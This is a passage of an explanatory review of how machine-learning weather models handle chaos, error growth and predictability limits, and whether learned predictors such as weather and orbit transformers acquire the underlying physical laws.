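The sevenfold loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. After a single 36-minute step, the network with all the variables already had an error about seven times larger than the network with only the slow ones. Errors that double every three hours hardly grow in that time, so the larger error must come from a poorer fit. The fast variables contain information about what the slow ones will do next, but they also made up 256 of the 264 variables (97%) in the training score. A network of the same size therefore had a much harder task, most of which was not directly related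 to forecasting the slow variables.

A network that had learned the full equations perfectly would have made perfect forecasts, because it started from the exact value of every variable. The experiment therefore shows that small scales can harm the forecasts of an imperfect network, because they are hard to learn and make its mistakes grow faster. It does not show that information about small scales is useless.

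Nobody can supply the starting values of every gust in the real atmosphere, so a model that simulates gusts will soon have different ones from the real ones. Suppose that the real gusts push the large-scale wind off course by a typical amount of 1, in an unpredictable direction. A model that includes only the average effect of gusts will have a typical error of 1, all of it from the real gusts. A model that simulates its own random gusts adds an unrelated push of the same size, which raises the typical error to √2, or about 1.4. Averaging many runs of that model would remove the added error.

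Leaving small scales unmodelled therefore limits a forecast's accuracy but still allows a good forecast of the large scales. This fits Hassanzadeh and colleagues' view that the networks learn the average effect of the small scales without reproducing their fast error growth, which helps explain why 40 years of data are enough.

### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues returned to Pangu-Weather to see whether the same trade-off occurs in a real weather model. Its developers had trained four networks on ERA5, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and intended the short-step networks only to fill in the hours between longer steps. The team ran each network on its own, without retraining. The time over which forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

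Small errors also grew differently. With 24-hour steps, they grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. With one-hour steps, smaller errors grew faster, and the growth started at small scales and spread to larger ones, much as in ICON. The tests used more precise arithmetic than usual, and identical starting states gave identical forecasts, so this growth did not come from the processor noise that Selz and Craig had found.

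Some of the divergence between forecasts was still unphysical. Once two forecasts are uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is twice the variance of either one, so physical spread cannot exceed that level. The one-hour network exceeded it at the smallest scales, which means it was producing small-scale energy that ERA5 barely contains. The forecasts also did not reliably diverge first where it was raining. The short-step networks can become unstable near the poles, so the researchers excluded those regions from their main measure of growth. They do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather.

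### Fast growth or accumulated mistakes

A one-hour network also needs 240 steps to make a ten-day forecast, while a 24-hour network needs 10, and each step adds a small error. If the errors are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a one-hour step must be about five times more accurate than a 24-hour step for the two forecasts to be equally accurate. If the errors are all in the same direction, it must be 24 times more accurate. Useful skill could therefore fall from 9.3 days to 2.0 even without the butterfly effect.

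Several experiments have found that networks taking short steps do worse over long forecasts than networks taking longer ones. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, compared a simple network that repeats one-hour steps with networks that jump straight to a chosen lead time. Beyond 12 hours, the direct jumps were more accurate. Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, describe GEM-3, a single network that can take steps from 1 to 24 hours long. Its forecasts with short steps are slightly better at first, but their skill falls faster. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that emulate simulations of plasma, a gas of charged particles. Networks with steps of two or three seconds mostly accumulated less error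 than those with one-second steps, even though the longer-step networks had less training data.

None of these comparisons can separate the two explanations, because a longer step means both fewer repetitions and coarser data. A better test keeps the step the same and changes only the training. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, did this with a network that had learned only from real states. Its one-hour predictions looked just like real weather to a meteorologist, but a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost every time. From the second step of a long forecast onwards, the network's input was its own previous output, so it was working outside its training data, and each new error took it further away. When Cai and Lin trained it further on its own one-step predictions, its long forecasts improved substantially.

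*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models with the same step. Aurora avoids the loss of skill seen in another model with six-hour steps, apparently because Aurora's developers also trained it on multi-step forecasts. NeuralGCM is an even clearer case. It takes one-hour steps, but its developers trained it on forecasts up to five days long, and Selz and Craig found only slow error growth when they ran it on an ordinary processor. A short step evidently does not have to produce fast growth, although NeuralGCM also differs from Pangu-Weather in solving the equations for the large-scale flow.

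Longer time steps do not always improve forecasts. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that a model with daily steps forecast the weather worse than one with six-hour steps. The paper attributes the gap to the daily model receiving fewer parameter updates during training, because the same archive provides only a quarter as many examples at daily steps.

At least part of Pangu-Weather's loss of skill with one-hour steps therefore probably comes from accumulated mistakes that better training could reduce. The comparison is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment, in which the researchers could change the variables while keeping the step fixed. Training the one-hour network further on forecasts several days long could settle the matter. If the network regained most of its skill but kept its fast error growth, then that growth did not cause the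 loss of skill.

### Energy and error growth in probabilistic models

Most of the models in these tests give a single forecast from each starting state. Probabilistic models receive random inputs and produce sharper forecasts, so they might represent small scales better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four of them: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, and the ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM. It compares 50 five-day forecasts from each with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using the same stormy starting date as Selz and Craig.

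GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS had about the right amount of energy in winds of every size, so their maps are not too smooth. NeuralGCM had too little in features smaller than about 600 kilometres. But only NeuralGCM reproduced, in weaker form, the way energy changes during a forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In that ensemble, small features lose energy over the five days while the very largest gain it, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a transfer from small scales to large. In FourCastNet 3 the energy of the small features hardly changed on average, and in GenCast and AIFS it increased.

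Chen and colleagues suspect that the increase comes from the random inputs. GenCast and AIFS use noise that is independent at each grid point, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise that varies smoothly over the map. The independent noise may keep adding small-scale energy. If this is right, a model can have the correct amount of small-scale energy for the wrong reason, because random noise replaces energy the flow should have lost. The evidence is indirect, since a change in energy at one scale does not show where the energy came from or went.

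In all four models, the largest differences between forecasts gradually moved from smaller scales to larger ones, as they should. Chen and colleagues also report that the models fail to reproduce the fast initial growth of small-scale differences, but their test was limited. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, forecasts from GenCast, AIFS and FourCastNet 3 already differed as much as they could at the first output, so the differences could not grow. Only NeuralGCM started with much less spread than the physics-based ensemble, and its spread did not grow quickly to the expected level. This finding agrees with Selz and Craig's, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one model and one date.

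### What the missing growth costs

An ensemble is useful only if its forecasts spread out as much as the real errors do. If small errors grow too slowly in a model, an ensemble made by slightly changing the starting state may be too narrow, which will make forecasters overconfident. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Pangu-Weather in which three ways of changing the starting state all produced ensembles that were too narrow.

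Probabilistic models can avoid this because they do not depend on small errors growing. Training adjusts how strongly the random inputs affect the forecasts until the spread roughly matches the errors in the record. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, all the test versions with random inputs had about the right spread on day five. WeatherNext 3's ensembles are too narrow, but its developers suspect other causes. Apparently, a model can have a realistic spread on average even if it misses the butterfly effect.

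An ensemble whose spread matches its error on average can still be too narrow on bad days. Suppose that the typical error is 1 on nine days out of ten, and 3 on the tenth, when thunderstorms disturb the large-scale flow. An ensemble with the same spread of 1.34 every day would match the root-mean-square error over all ten days, but on the stormy day it would be less than half as wide as it should be. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing growth harms everyday forecasts, but they say it might do so during a severe outbreak of thunderstorms over a continent such as North America, or when a hurricane moves into the middle latitudes and turns into a different kind of storm. Both events can upset the forecast for regions far downstream. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the problem also affects ensembles at lead times of several weeks.

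Missing the butterfly effect does little harm to most forecasts because today's starting states are still quite inaccurate. Selz and Craig estimate that the effect takes over only when the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its present level. Above that level, large-scale errors grow directly, and learned models represent this growth well. The omission would matter more if observations became much better. A weather service that used Pangu-Weather to decide whether more accurate instruments were worth buying would expect each improvement to extend the forecast by as much as the last, whereas in ICON the gains run out.

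## How far ahead any predictor can see

The atmosphere has a butterfly effect even if the model forecasting it does not. If chaos limits how far ahead the weather can be known, the limit applies equally to a neural network, a program that solves the equations, and any better predictor. People have extended the same reasoning to intelligence in general, usually illustrating it with a system much simpler than the weather.

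### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, however much computing power it has. His example is an idealised pinball table with three round discs near the top, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres. The gap L between any two discs is at least 5 centimetres. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

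Imagine two balls heading for a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They strike the curved edge at slightly different points, where the edge faces in directions that differ by an angle dθ. From the geometry of a circle, dθ is at least db/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two outgoing paths differ by twice that angle, 2dθ. The balls then travel at least a distance L to the next disc, and by the time they reach it they are separated by at least

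2L × dθ ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 db

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An atom is about 10^-10 metres wide, and 5^12 is about 244 million, so an uncertainty of one atom's width grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disc might miss it. A more precise starting position would not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make the ball's velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the game more than 12 bounces ahead, even with a perfect simulation.

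The limit is also not far above what people can do. By the same arithmetic, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A machine a million times more precise could predict only eight or nine more.

Heninger concedes that the game's rules are simple and that a ball whose position was known perfectly would be perfectly predictable. Heninger also grants that a superintelligence with better cameras or more precisely made parts might predict, say, eight bounces better than we can. The most important concession is that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so they spend as little time as possible in the chaotic part of the table. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. It also shows that a player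 can do very well without predicting the chaotic part.

The argument applies equally to people, who can't predict 13 pinball bounces either, yet have flown to the moon and live in Antarctica. So this limit on prediction doesn't show that a machine would fail at things people already do. To show that no machine could do much better than people, we would need to know that people have already found most of the regularities, and the pinball calculation is no evidence either way.

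An agent can also steer a chaotic system. Suppose the player has a camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and can nudge the ball after every bounce. The uncertainty grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and then the camera cuts it back to a tenth. The player never has to predict more than one bounce ahead, and small nudges are enough because the discs amplify them just as they amplify errors. Steering can sometimes remove the chaos altogether. A double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. Many plans don't need the prediction at all, as when a city builds drains for heavy rain without knowing when the next storm will come.

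Steering a chaotic system requires constant observation and repeated correction. A player who loses sight of the ball loses control of it a few bounces later. Weather forecasters cannot nudge the jet stream back on course every few hours, so they cannot avoid the limit on how far ahead they can predict and can only find out where it is.

### Where the two-week limit came from

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, three years before Lorenz published the butterfly effect. The report extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days, and so grew about sevenfold in two weeks. An estimate made this way depends on how accurate the starting state is as well as on the atmosphere.

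Lorenz's 1969 paper gave a reason to expect a limit to prediction that better observations could not extend, but it was less suited to estimating that limit. Critics cited by Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's model had no friction and left out the process by which large storms draw energy from temperature contrasts. Lorenz later acknowledged the problem.

More recent estimates come from twin experiments like Selz and Craig's, which time how long two nearly identical runs of a detailed model take to become as different as they will ever be. One run stands in for the real atmosphere, so the forecasting model is perfect by design. In experiments published between 2018 and 2020, the differences levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Selz and Craig's figure for ICON is shorter partly because they stopped timing well before the differences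 levelled off. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that, in practice, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Ensembles do better, with some skill up to about 23 days, because averaging many runs cancels some of the random error.

The horizon also depends on what we want to forecast. Kieu notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the height of the 500-millibar surface, so it is best understood as a round number for the large-scale flow. The range is one to three days for the intensity of a tropical cyclone that has reached its peak, and one or two days for rain from thunderstorms.

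All the twin experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure the model's predictability, which may differ from the atmosphere's. A forecast of the real atmosphere that stayed accurate for a month would be much more direct evidence that the limit is wrong.

### Month-long forecasts fitted in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim looked for such forecasts by working backwards from weather that had already happened. They chose 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and used the small version of GraphCast, whose training data did not include that year. For each starting time they ran a forecast from the ERA5 state, measured its error against what ERA5 recorded over the following days, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect that error. Then they changed all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced it:

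new state = old state − η × gradient of the error

Here η sets the size of the change. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that the network stays fixed and its input changes. Fitting a long forecast all at once is difficult because the error depends very irregularly on the starting state. Vonich and Hakim therefore began with two-day forecasts, ran up to 100 rounds of changes, and extended the forecast by three days at a time until they reached 14 days.

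The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by between 77% and 91% in each of the 732 cases. These are squared errors, so the typical unsquared error fell to a little over a third of its original size. After day 14, the end of the fitted period, the errors grew at their normal pace again, and the advantage disappeared by about day 30.

For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure with more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts on day 5. The anomaly correlation for the 500-millibar height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days. The changes to the starting states were small, about the size of the errors in real starting states. They were typically about five metres in the 500-millibar height and, in the 732 shorter fits, a third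 of a degree in the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up.

An adjusted starting state can improve a forecast either because it is closer to the true weather or because it cancels out a fault in the model. If GraphCast warmed the tropics too quickly, for instance, starting it with tropics that were too cold would help. To separate these effects, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 adjusted states. The benefit peaked on day four, when the error was 21% lower on average, compared with 62% lower in GraphCast that day. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

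Differences in the models' inputs and grids explain part of the gap. Pangu-Weather takes one starting state rather than GraphCast's two, so it received only half of each adjustment. It also has no inputs for vertical wind or rainfall, and the states had to be interpolated to its finer grid. Even so, much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from compensating for its own errors. An earlier study by the same researchers, of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, found that both models improved by similar amounts at ten days, but the larger sample shows that this was not typical.

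Some of the adjustment seems to correct the weather record. On average, it strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But when Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, errors fell by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain depends on changes tailored to a particular date.

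Vonich and Hakim also checked two other possible explanations. The first was that minimising squared error might have favoured starting states that lead to blurred forecasts. Blurring would weaken the forecasts' departures from normal weather, but for most variables these stayed about as strong as in ERA5 and matched the observed pattern much better. Humidity was smoothed the most, and after 25 to 30 days the departures became too strong, probably because GraphCast is unstable in very long runs. The second possible explanation was that GraphCast benefited from being scored against the reanalysis it was trained on. To test this, they took both the starting states and the outcomes for 12 dates from MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis, and the improvements were as large or slightly larger.

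### Whether a fitted starting state shows that the weather was predictable

The more serious objection is that the procedure uses the weather it is supposed to forecast. A simple chaotic rule illustrates the problem. The rule starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and doubles it at every step, subtracting 1 whenever the result is 1 or more. A step counts as "heads" if x is below one half and "tails" otherwise. For any 30 tosses of a real coin, some starting value of x reproduces them all, because each binary digit of x determines one toss. Anyone who has the results can work out such a value, but the tosses were random, so it doesn't help predict the thirty-first. Similarly, a chaotic model can match a long, unpredictable record if we can choose its starting state precisely enough.

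GraphCast's month-long forecasts resemble this in that longer fits need finer adjustments. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days in the main experiment because ordinary computer arithmetic was becoming too imprecise. In their twin experiment with GraphCast, small errors doubled about once a day from day 3 onwards. At that rate, errors grow more than 100 million times larger between day 3 and day 30. An error in the height of the 500-millibar surface would have to be less than a thousandth of a millimetre on day 3 to stay below 50 metres on day 30, and no weather balloon will ever measure height that precisely.

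The coin is a poor comparison in another respect. Its rule uses one digit per toss, whereas Vonich and Hakim adjusted two states of the atmosphere to match the next 128. Weather changes gradually, so those 128 states are far from independent, but a model with badly wrong dynamics could hardly have followed them all. Running the procedure ten times longer brought almost no further improvement, so it could not fit just anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GraphCast can produce at least one weather history that stays close to the real one for about a month. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have picked out that history in advance.

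Vonich and Hakim draw a stronger conclusion. They reason that if small-scale errors ended predictability after two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that. Such states exist, so they suggest that small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly, and that the missing butterfly effect in learned models may not be a defect. The coin example casts doubt on the first step of this argument. An adjusted starting state could give a skilful forecast because it compensates for gusts that nobody could have foreseen, just as the right value of x compensates for the random tosses.

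Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently from the twin experiments, as the lead time after which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error. By this definition, atmospheric forecasts could have a limit of more than 30 days even if nearly identical states always diverge within two or three weeks. They acknowledge that the result concerns only large-scale weather, because the small GraphCast's grid points are about 110 kilometres apart.

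Researchers could help settle the matter with ICON, a physics-based model. They could run it twice from states that differ only in their gusts, let the runs diverge, and then fit GraphCast's starting state to each run separately. If GraphCast then matched both runs for a month, we would learn little about predictability from a successful fit, because the gusts did decide the outcome in ICON. If both fits failed after two or three weeks, GraphCast's success with the real atmosphere would suggest that ICON exaggerates the influence of gusts.

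None of this helps forecasters yet, because Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem. Their results suggest that it is a hard one. The adjustments for one date lose most of their resemblance to those for later dates within about a day and a half, so a correction found for one day is of little use for the next.

### Forecasting averages and odds

Even if day-to-day weather were strictly unpredictable beyond two weeks, forecasters could still estimate the odds of different conditions in week four. Similarly, nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 20 bounces, but someone who has recorded 10,000 launches can estimate how often the ball leaves through each gap. Tilting the table to the left shifts those odds in a way that can also be learned. In the atmosphere, slow influences shift the odds. They include sea surface temperature, soil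 moisture, disturbances of the stratospheric winds, and the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of heavy cloud and rain that travels eastwards around the tropics over a month or two.

These influences are weak compared with ordinary changes in the weather. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores weekly averages when testing forecasts two to six weeks ahead. Suppose a warm sea adds one degree to the temperature every day for a week, while passing weather raises or lowers each day's temperature by about three degrees. If the days were independent, averaging them would reduce the effect of passing weather to 3/√7, or about 1.1 degrees, roughly the size of the sea's effect. Real weather is similar from one day to the next, so averaging helps less than this.

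ECMWF has tested such forecasts since August 2025 in a competition called the AI Weather Quest. Every week, teams forecast temperature, rainfall and air pressure for days 19–25 and days 26–32. For each place, they give a probability for each of five ranges that are equally likely in its usual weather, such as the coldest fifth to the warmest fifth for temperature. Teams submit their forecasts before the weather happens, so they can't use the kind of hindsight that Vonich and Hakim relied on.

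A probability forecast is rarely simply right or wrong, so the competition uses the ranked probability score:

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₅ − O₅)²

F₂, for example, is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in one of the two lowest ranges, and O₂ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the organisers combine the scores over all places and weeks, weighted by area, and compare them with the scores of a baseline that always gives each range 20%. As with hurricane forecasts, the skill is the fraction by which the forecast improves on the baseline, so a perfect forecast has a skill of 1.

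Scores this far ahead are low even for excellent forecasts. Suppose the sea has shifted the true odds to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, from the coldest range to the warmest, and a forecaster knows this exactly. The warmest range is then three times as likely as the coldest, but the expected RPS is 0.735 for the forecaster and 0.80 for the baseline, so the skill is only about 0.08. No forecast could have a better expected score without knowing more about the outcome than these odds.

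### Results three and four weeks ahead

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first six months of the competition, in which 42 teams took part. MicroDuet, entered by a team that includes Microsoft researchers, led throughout and significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model on all three variables at both lead times. Models that used only past data did less well. The best of them, one of ECMWF's AIFS models, showed little significant improvement on the physics-based forecasts except for rainfall.

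MicroDuet, described in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), corrects physics-based forecasts and so depends on them. One program learns how far off the forecast probabilities have usually been for a given place, time of year and range of outcomes. Another blends the forecast with recent observations and the usual climate. MicroDuet averages the two programs' outputs. It does this for both ECMWF's ensemble and a version of that ensemble that a neural network has already improved, then combines the results.

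The correction matters most for rainfall. From September to November 2025, the physics-based models of six weather centres all predicted rainfall less well than the baseline, even after the standard adjustments for known biases. The average of the six forecasts had a small positive skill. MicroDuet's skill was 0.06 to 0.07, which was twice the skill of that average in week three and three times its skill in week four.

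Guan and colleagues also tested the method on ECMWF's forecasts for 2016 to 2024. The raw forecasts of temperature and pressure were worse than the baseline, and the corrected ones were consistently better. Chaos cannot have been the only reason the raw forecasts failed, because a program could learn part of the error from past cases and remove it. A model that loses its skill after three weeks may therefore be biased, and the atmosphere may still be predictable beyond that point.

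They also mention one striking success, a November 2025 forecast of severe cold in the eastern United States in mid-December. A single case is weak evidence, because a forecaster who issues odds for the whole world every week will sometimes be right about something dramatic. Scores over many weeks are much more informative. Two of the paper's authors work at ECMWF and helped write its analysis of the competition, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) notes that the scoring programs are public. MicroDuet may not have kept its lead, since the top scorers named in ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* for March to May 2026 are three other teams.

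AIFS-SUBS is more relevant to the question of whether a network can do without the equations. It is ECMWF's first learned model designed for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, and it does not correct a physics-based forecast, though it starts from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. It forecasts in 24-hour steps to limit the build-up of errors. Schloer and colleagues tested it on the years 2007 to 2011, which they had left out of its training. Overall, it was about as skilful as ECMWF's physics-based model, with smaller average biases. It did especially well on the clouds and rain of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, where its correlation with observations stayed above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model.

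Schloer and colleagues warn that the eight-day gain may not hold up, because five years contain few separate episodes of the MJO. The network also trained on the years before and after the test period, so it may have learned something about the climate of the test years. The live competition avoids this problem. Over its 29 weeks, a version of the network trained only on ERA5 had about the same average skill as the physics-based model. The physics-based model was better on temperature, and the network was better on rainfall in week three.

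The network was trained on no more than three days at a time, and Schloer and colleagues found that longer training runs did not improve the scores. Any skill in week four must therefore come from repeatedly applying what the network learned about changes over one to three days, rather than from memorising which weather tends to follow which a month later.

Learned models also make it easier to run the large ensembles needed to measure small shifts in the odds. If the true probability of an outcome is 20%, an ensemble of 50 runs will typically be off by about 6 percentage points through chance alone, which is as large as many of the shifts forecasters are looking for. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is a little over 1 point. AIFS-SUBS uses about 200 times less energy per run than ECMWF's physics-based model, partly because its grid is coarser, so ensembles of that size are practical.

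Forecasts for weeks three and four can probably improve on their present scores. AIFS-SUBS forecasts only the atmosphere, although much of the predictability at this range comes from the ocean and land, which its developers plan to add. The number of models that beat the baseline has also grown, but ECMWF found in August 2026 that most of the increase came from new entrants, while the number of established models with positive skill had stayed about the same. Skill was particularly high during the current phase of the El Niño cycle. Unusual sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific make some kinds of weather more likely over much of the world for months, so any forecaster can predict more.

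## Whether learned predictors acquire the mechanism anyway

AIFS-SUBS forecasts skilfully three and four weeks ahead, which suggests that it learned something general about how the weather changes. If what it learned amounts to the physical equations, we can learn little from its success about whether a predictor needs to model the mechanism.

Predicting a system well, responding correctly to interventions on it, and containing something like its underlying law are three different things. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and an astronomer who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict its future ones very accurately. But if a giant rocket halved the Earth's speed, the fitted ellipse would still give a year of 12 months, while Newton's laws give a much narrower orbit that takes about five. Newton's law of gravity also answers questions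 unrelated to planetary orbits, such as how fast an apple falls.

### Small systems with known equations

Predictors are easiest to check on systems whose equations we know. One example is the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes the flickering edge of a flame. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak, Brian Hunt and colleagues used a reservoir computer to forecast it from past data alone. A reservoir computer is a large network with fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the final step, which turns the network's activity into a forecast.

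The forecasts followed the true solution for about eight Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so it allows comparisons between fast and slow systems. Over eight Lyapunov times an error grows by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, so the network's early errors must have been thousands of times smaller than the errors that spoiled the forecast.

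A reservoir computer learns one system at a time. More recently, researchers have tested large networks, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, that are pretrained on many kinds of time series. Given a short stretch of an unfamiliar system's past, these networks forecast what follows without further training. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tried this on 135 chaotic systems. The forecasts were competitive with those of networks trained on each system, particularly when data were scarce. Even after the forecasts diverged from the true path, the larger models kept producing paths with the right overall shape and statistics.

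Part of this ability comes from copying. Zhang and Gilpin found that the models find an earlier stretch of their input that resembles the latest one and repeat what came next. They call this context parroting. *Context parroting* (2025) compares a program that does only this with leading pretrained models, including one designed for dynamical systems. The program was more accurate than all of them and needed less computation, especially when the input was long.

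Context parroting is essentially Lorenz's search for analogues, and it succeeds here because small systems often return close to earlier states. Copying also reproduces the long-run statistics, because the copied values come from the system's real history. Correct statistics are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a law. Learned weather models cannot copy from their input in this way, since it contains only one or two recent states.

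A good forecaster can also have the wrong dynamics, like the Lorenz 96 networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on the slow variables alone.

Data may also leave part of a system's behaviour completely open. Many systems settle into one of several long-run behaviours depending on where they start, and the starting states that lead to the same behaviour form a basin of attraction. Compare two rules for a single quantity x:

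dx/dt = x − x³

dx/dt = x − |x|³

For positive x the rules are identical, and x always settles at 1. If x starts out negative, it settles at −1 under the first rule and goes towards minus infinity under the second. A network trained only on positive values could fit every observation and still be wrong about negative values, however much data it had. Its predictions there depend on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when several fit the data.

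### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a way to measure inductive bias. In one example, a walker on a row of five squares can step left, step right or stay put. Starting from the first square, the sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end on the second. The researchers give every square a random label, 0 or 1, and each sequence takes the label of the square where it ends. They train the network briefly on some labelled sequences and ask it to label others. A network that tracks the walker's position should give both sequences the same label. Repeating the test with many random labellings shows whether the network's guesses depend on the position or on something else.

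One of the networks tested was a transformer, the type behind most language models. Its top prediction for the next move was always legal. But it scored only 0.48 out of 1 for giving the same label to sequences that end on the same square.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of the positions of a sun and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Under Newton's laws, what happens next depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore retrained the network on 100 small tasks, each of which was to compute a simple function of those quantities. The retrained network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and its answers also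 differed between orbits whose states were very similar.

They also retrained it to give the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's estimates of the rest were poor. They then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so distance made no difference at all. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's formula every time.

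A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that the networks instead learn only as much as their original task requires. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict legal moves and retrained it to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The orbit network may also have learned only what it needed. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was essentially an ellipse and a network could predict it without calculating any forces.

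Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numerical coordinates, added noise during training to make the forecasts more stable, and varied how many past positions the network received. They checked whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce the force or the dimensions of the ellipse.

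With only two past positions, the internal numbers gave the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions it was the other way round. The reason is easy to see from an approximate formula for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

To predict an orbiting body's next position from its last two, a network needs the body's acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long forecasts because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the network that represented the force less precisely.

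Liu and colleagues show that a general-purpose network can learn to represent a force without being told about it. Their case was easier in one respect, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would apply such a quantity to a new task, which it might not do even if researchers can read the quantity out of it.

Learned weather models are more like the network with two positions, because they cannot fit a curve through a long history. They should therefore tend to learn a rule for how each state leads to the next, although many of the processes involved are much shorter than one time step.

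### Disturbing the weather inside a network

Meteorologists know how the atmosphere responds to many simple disturbances, so we can test whether a weather model responds the same way, even though we can't look inside it for a law as short as Newton's. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in the training data. At every step they subtracted the change Pangu-Weather would make to the undisturbed average, which left only the effects of the disturbance they added. These effects spread outwards much as they do in the real atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to change the weather all over the globe at once, because nothing in the training forces effects to spread at a finite speed.

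The most demanding experiment tested how wind responds to a change in pressure. Air starts to flow towards low pressure, but the Earth's rotation deflects it until it blows around the low. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500-millibar surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific without changing the wind to match, which put the two far from their usual balance. After an hour the added wind was blowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning to the right. After six hours it blew almost parallel to the height contours, and the low had filled by 42 metres. The timing was about right for that latitude. At the equator, where rotation has little effect on horizontal winds, the wind turned more slowly.

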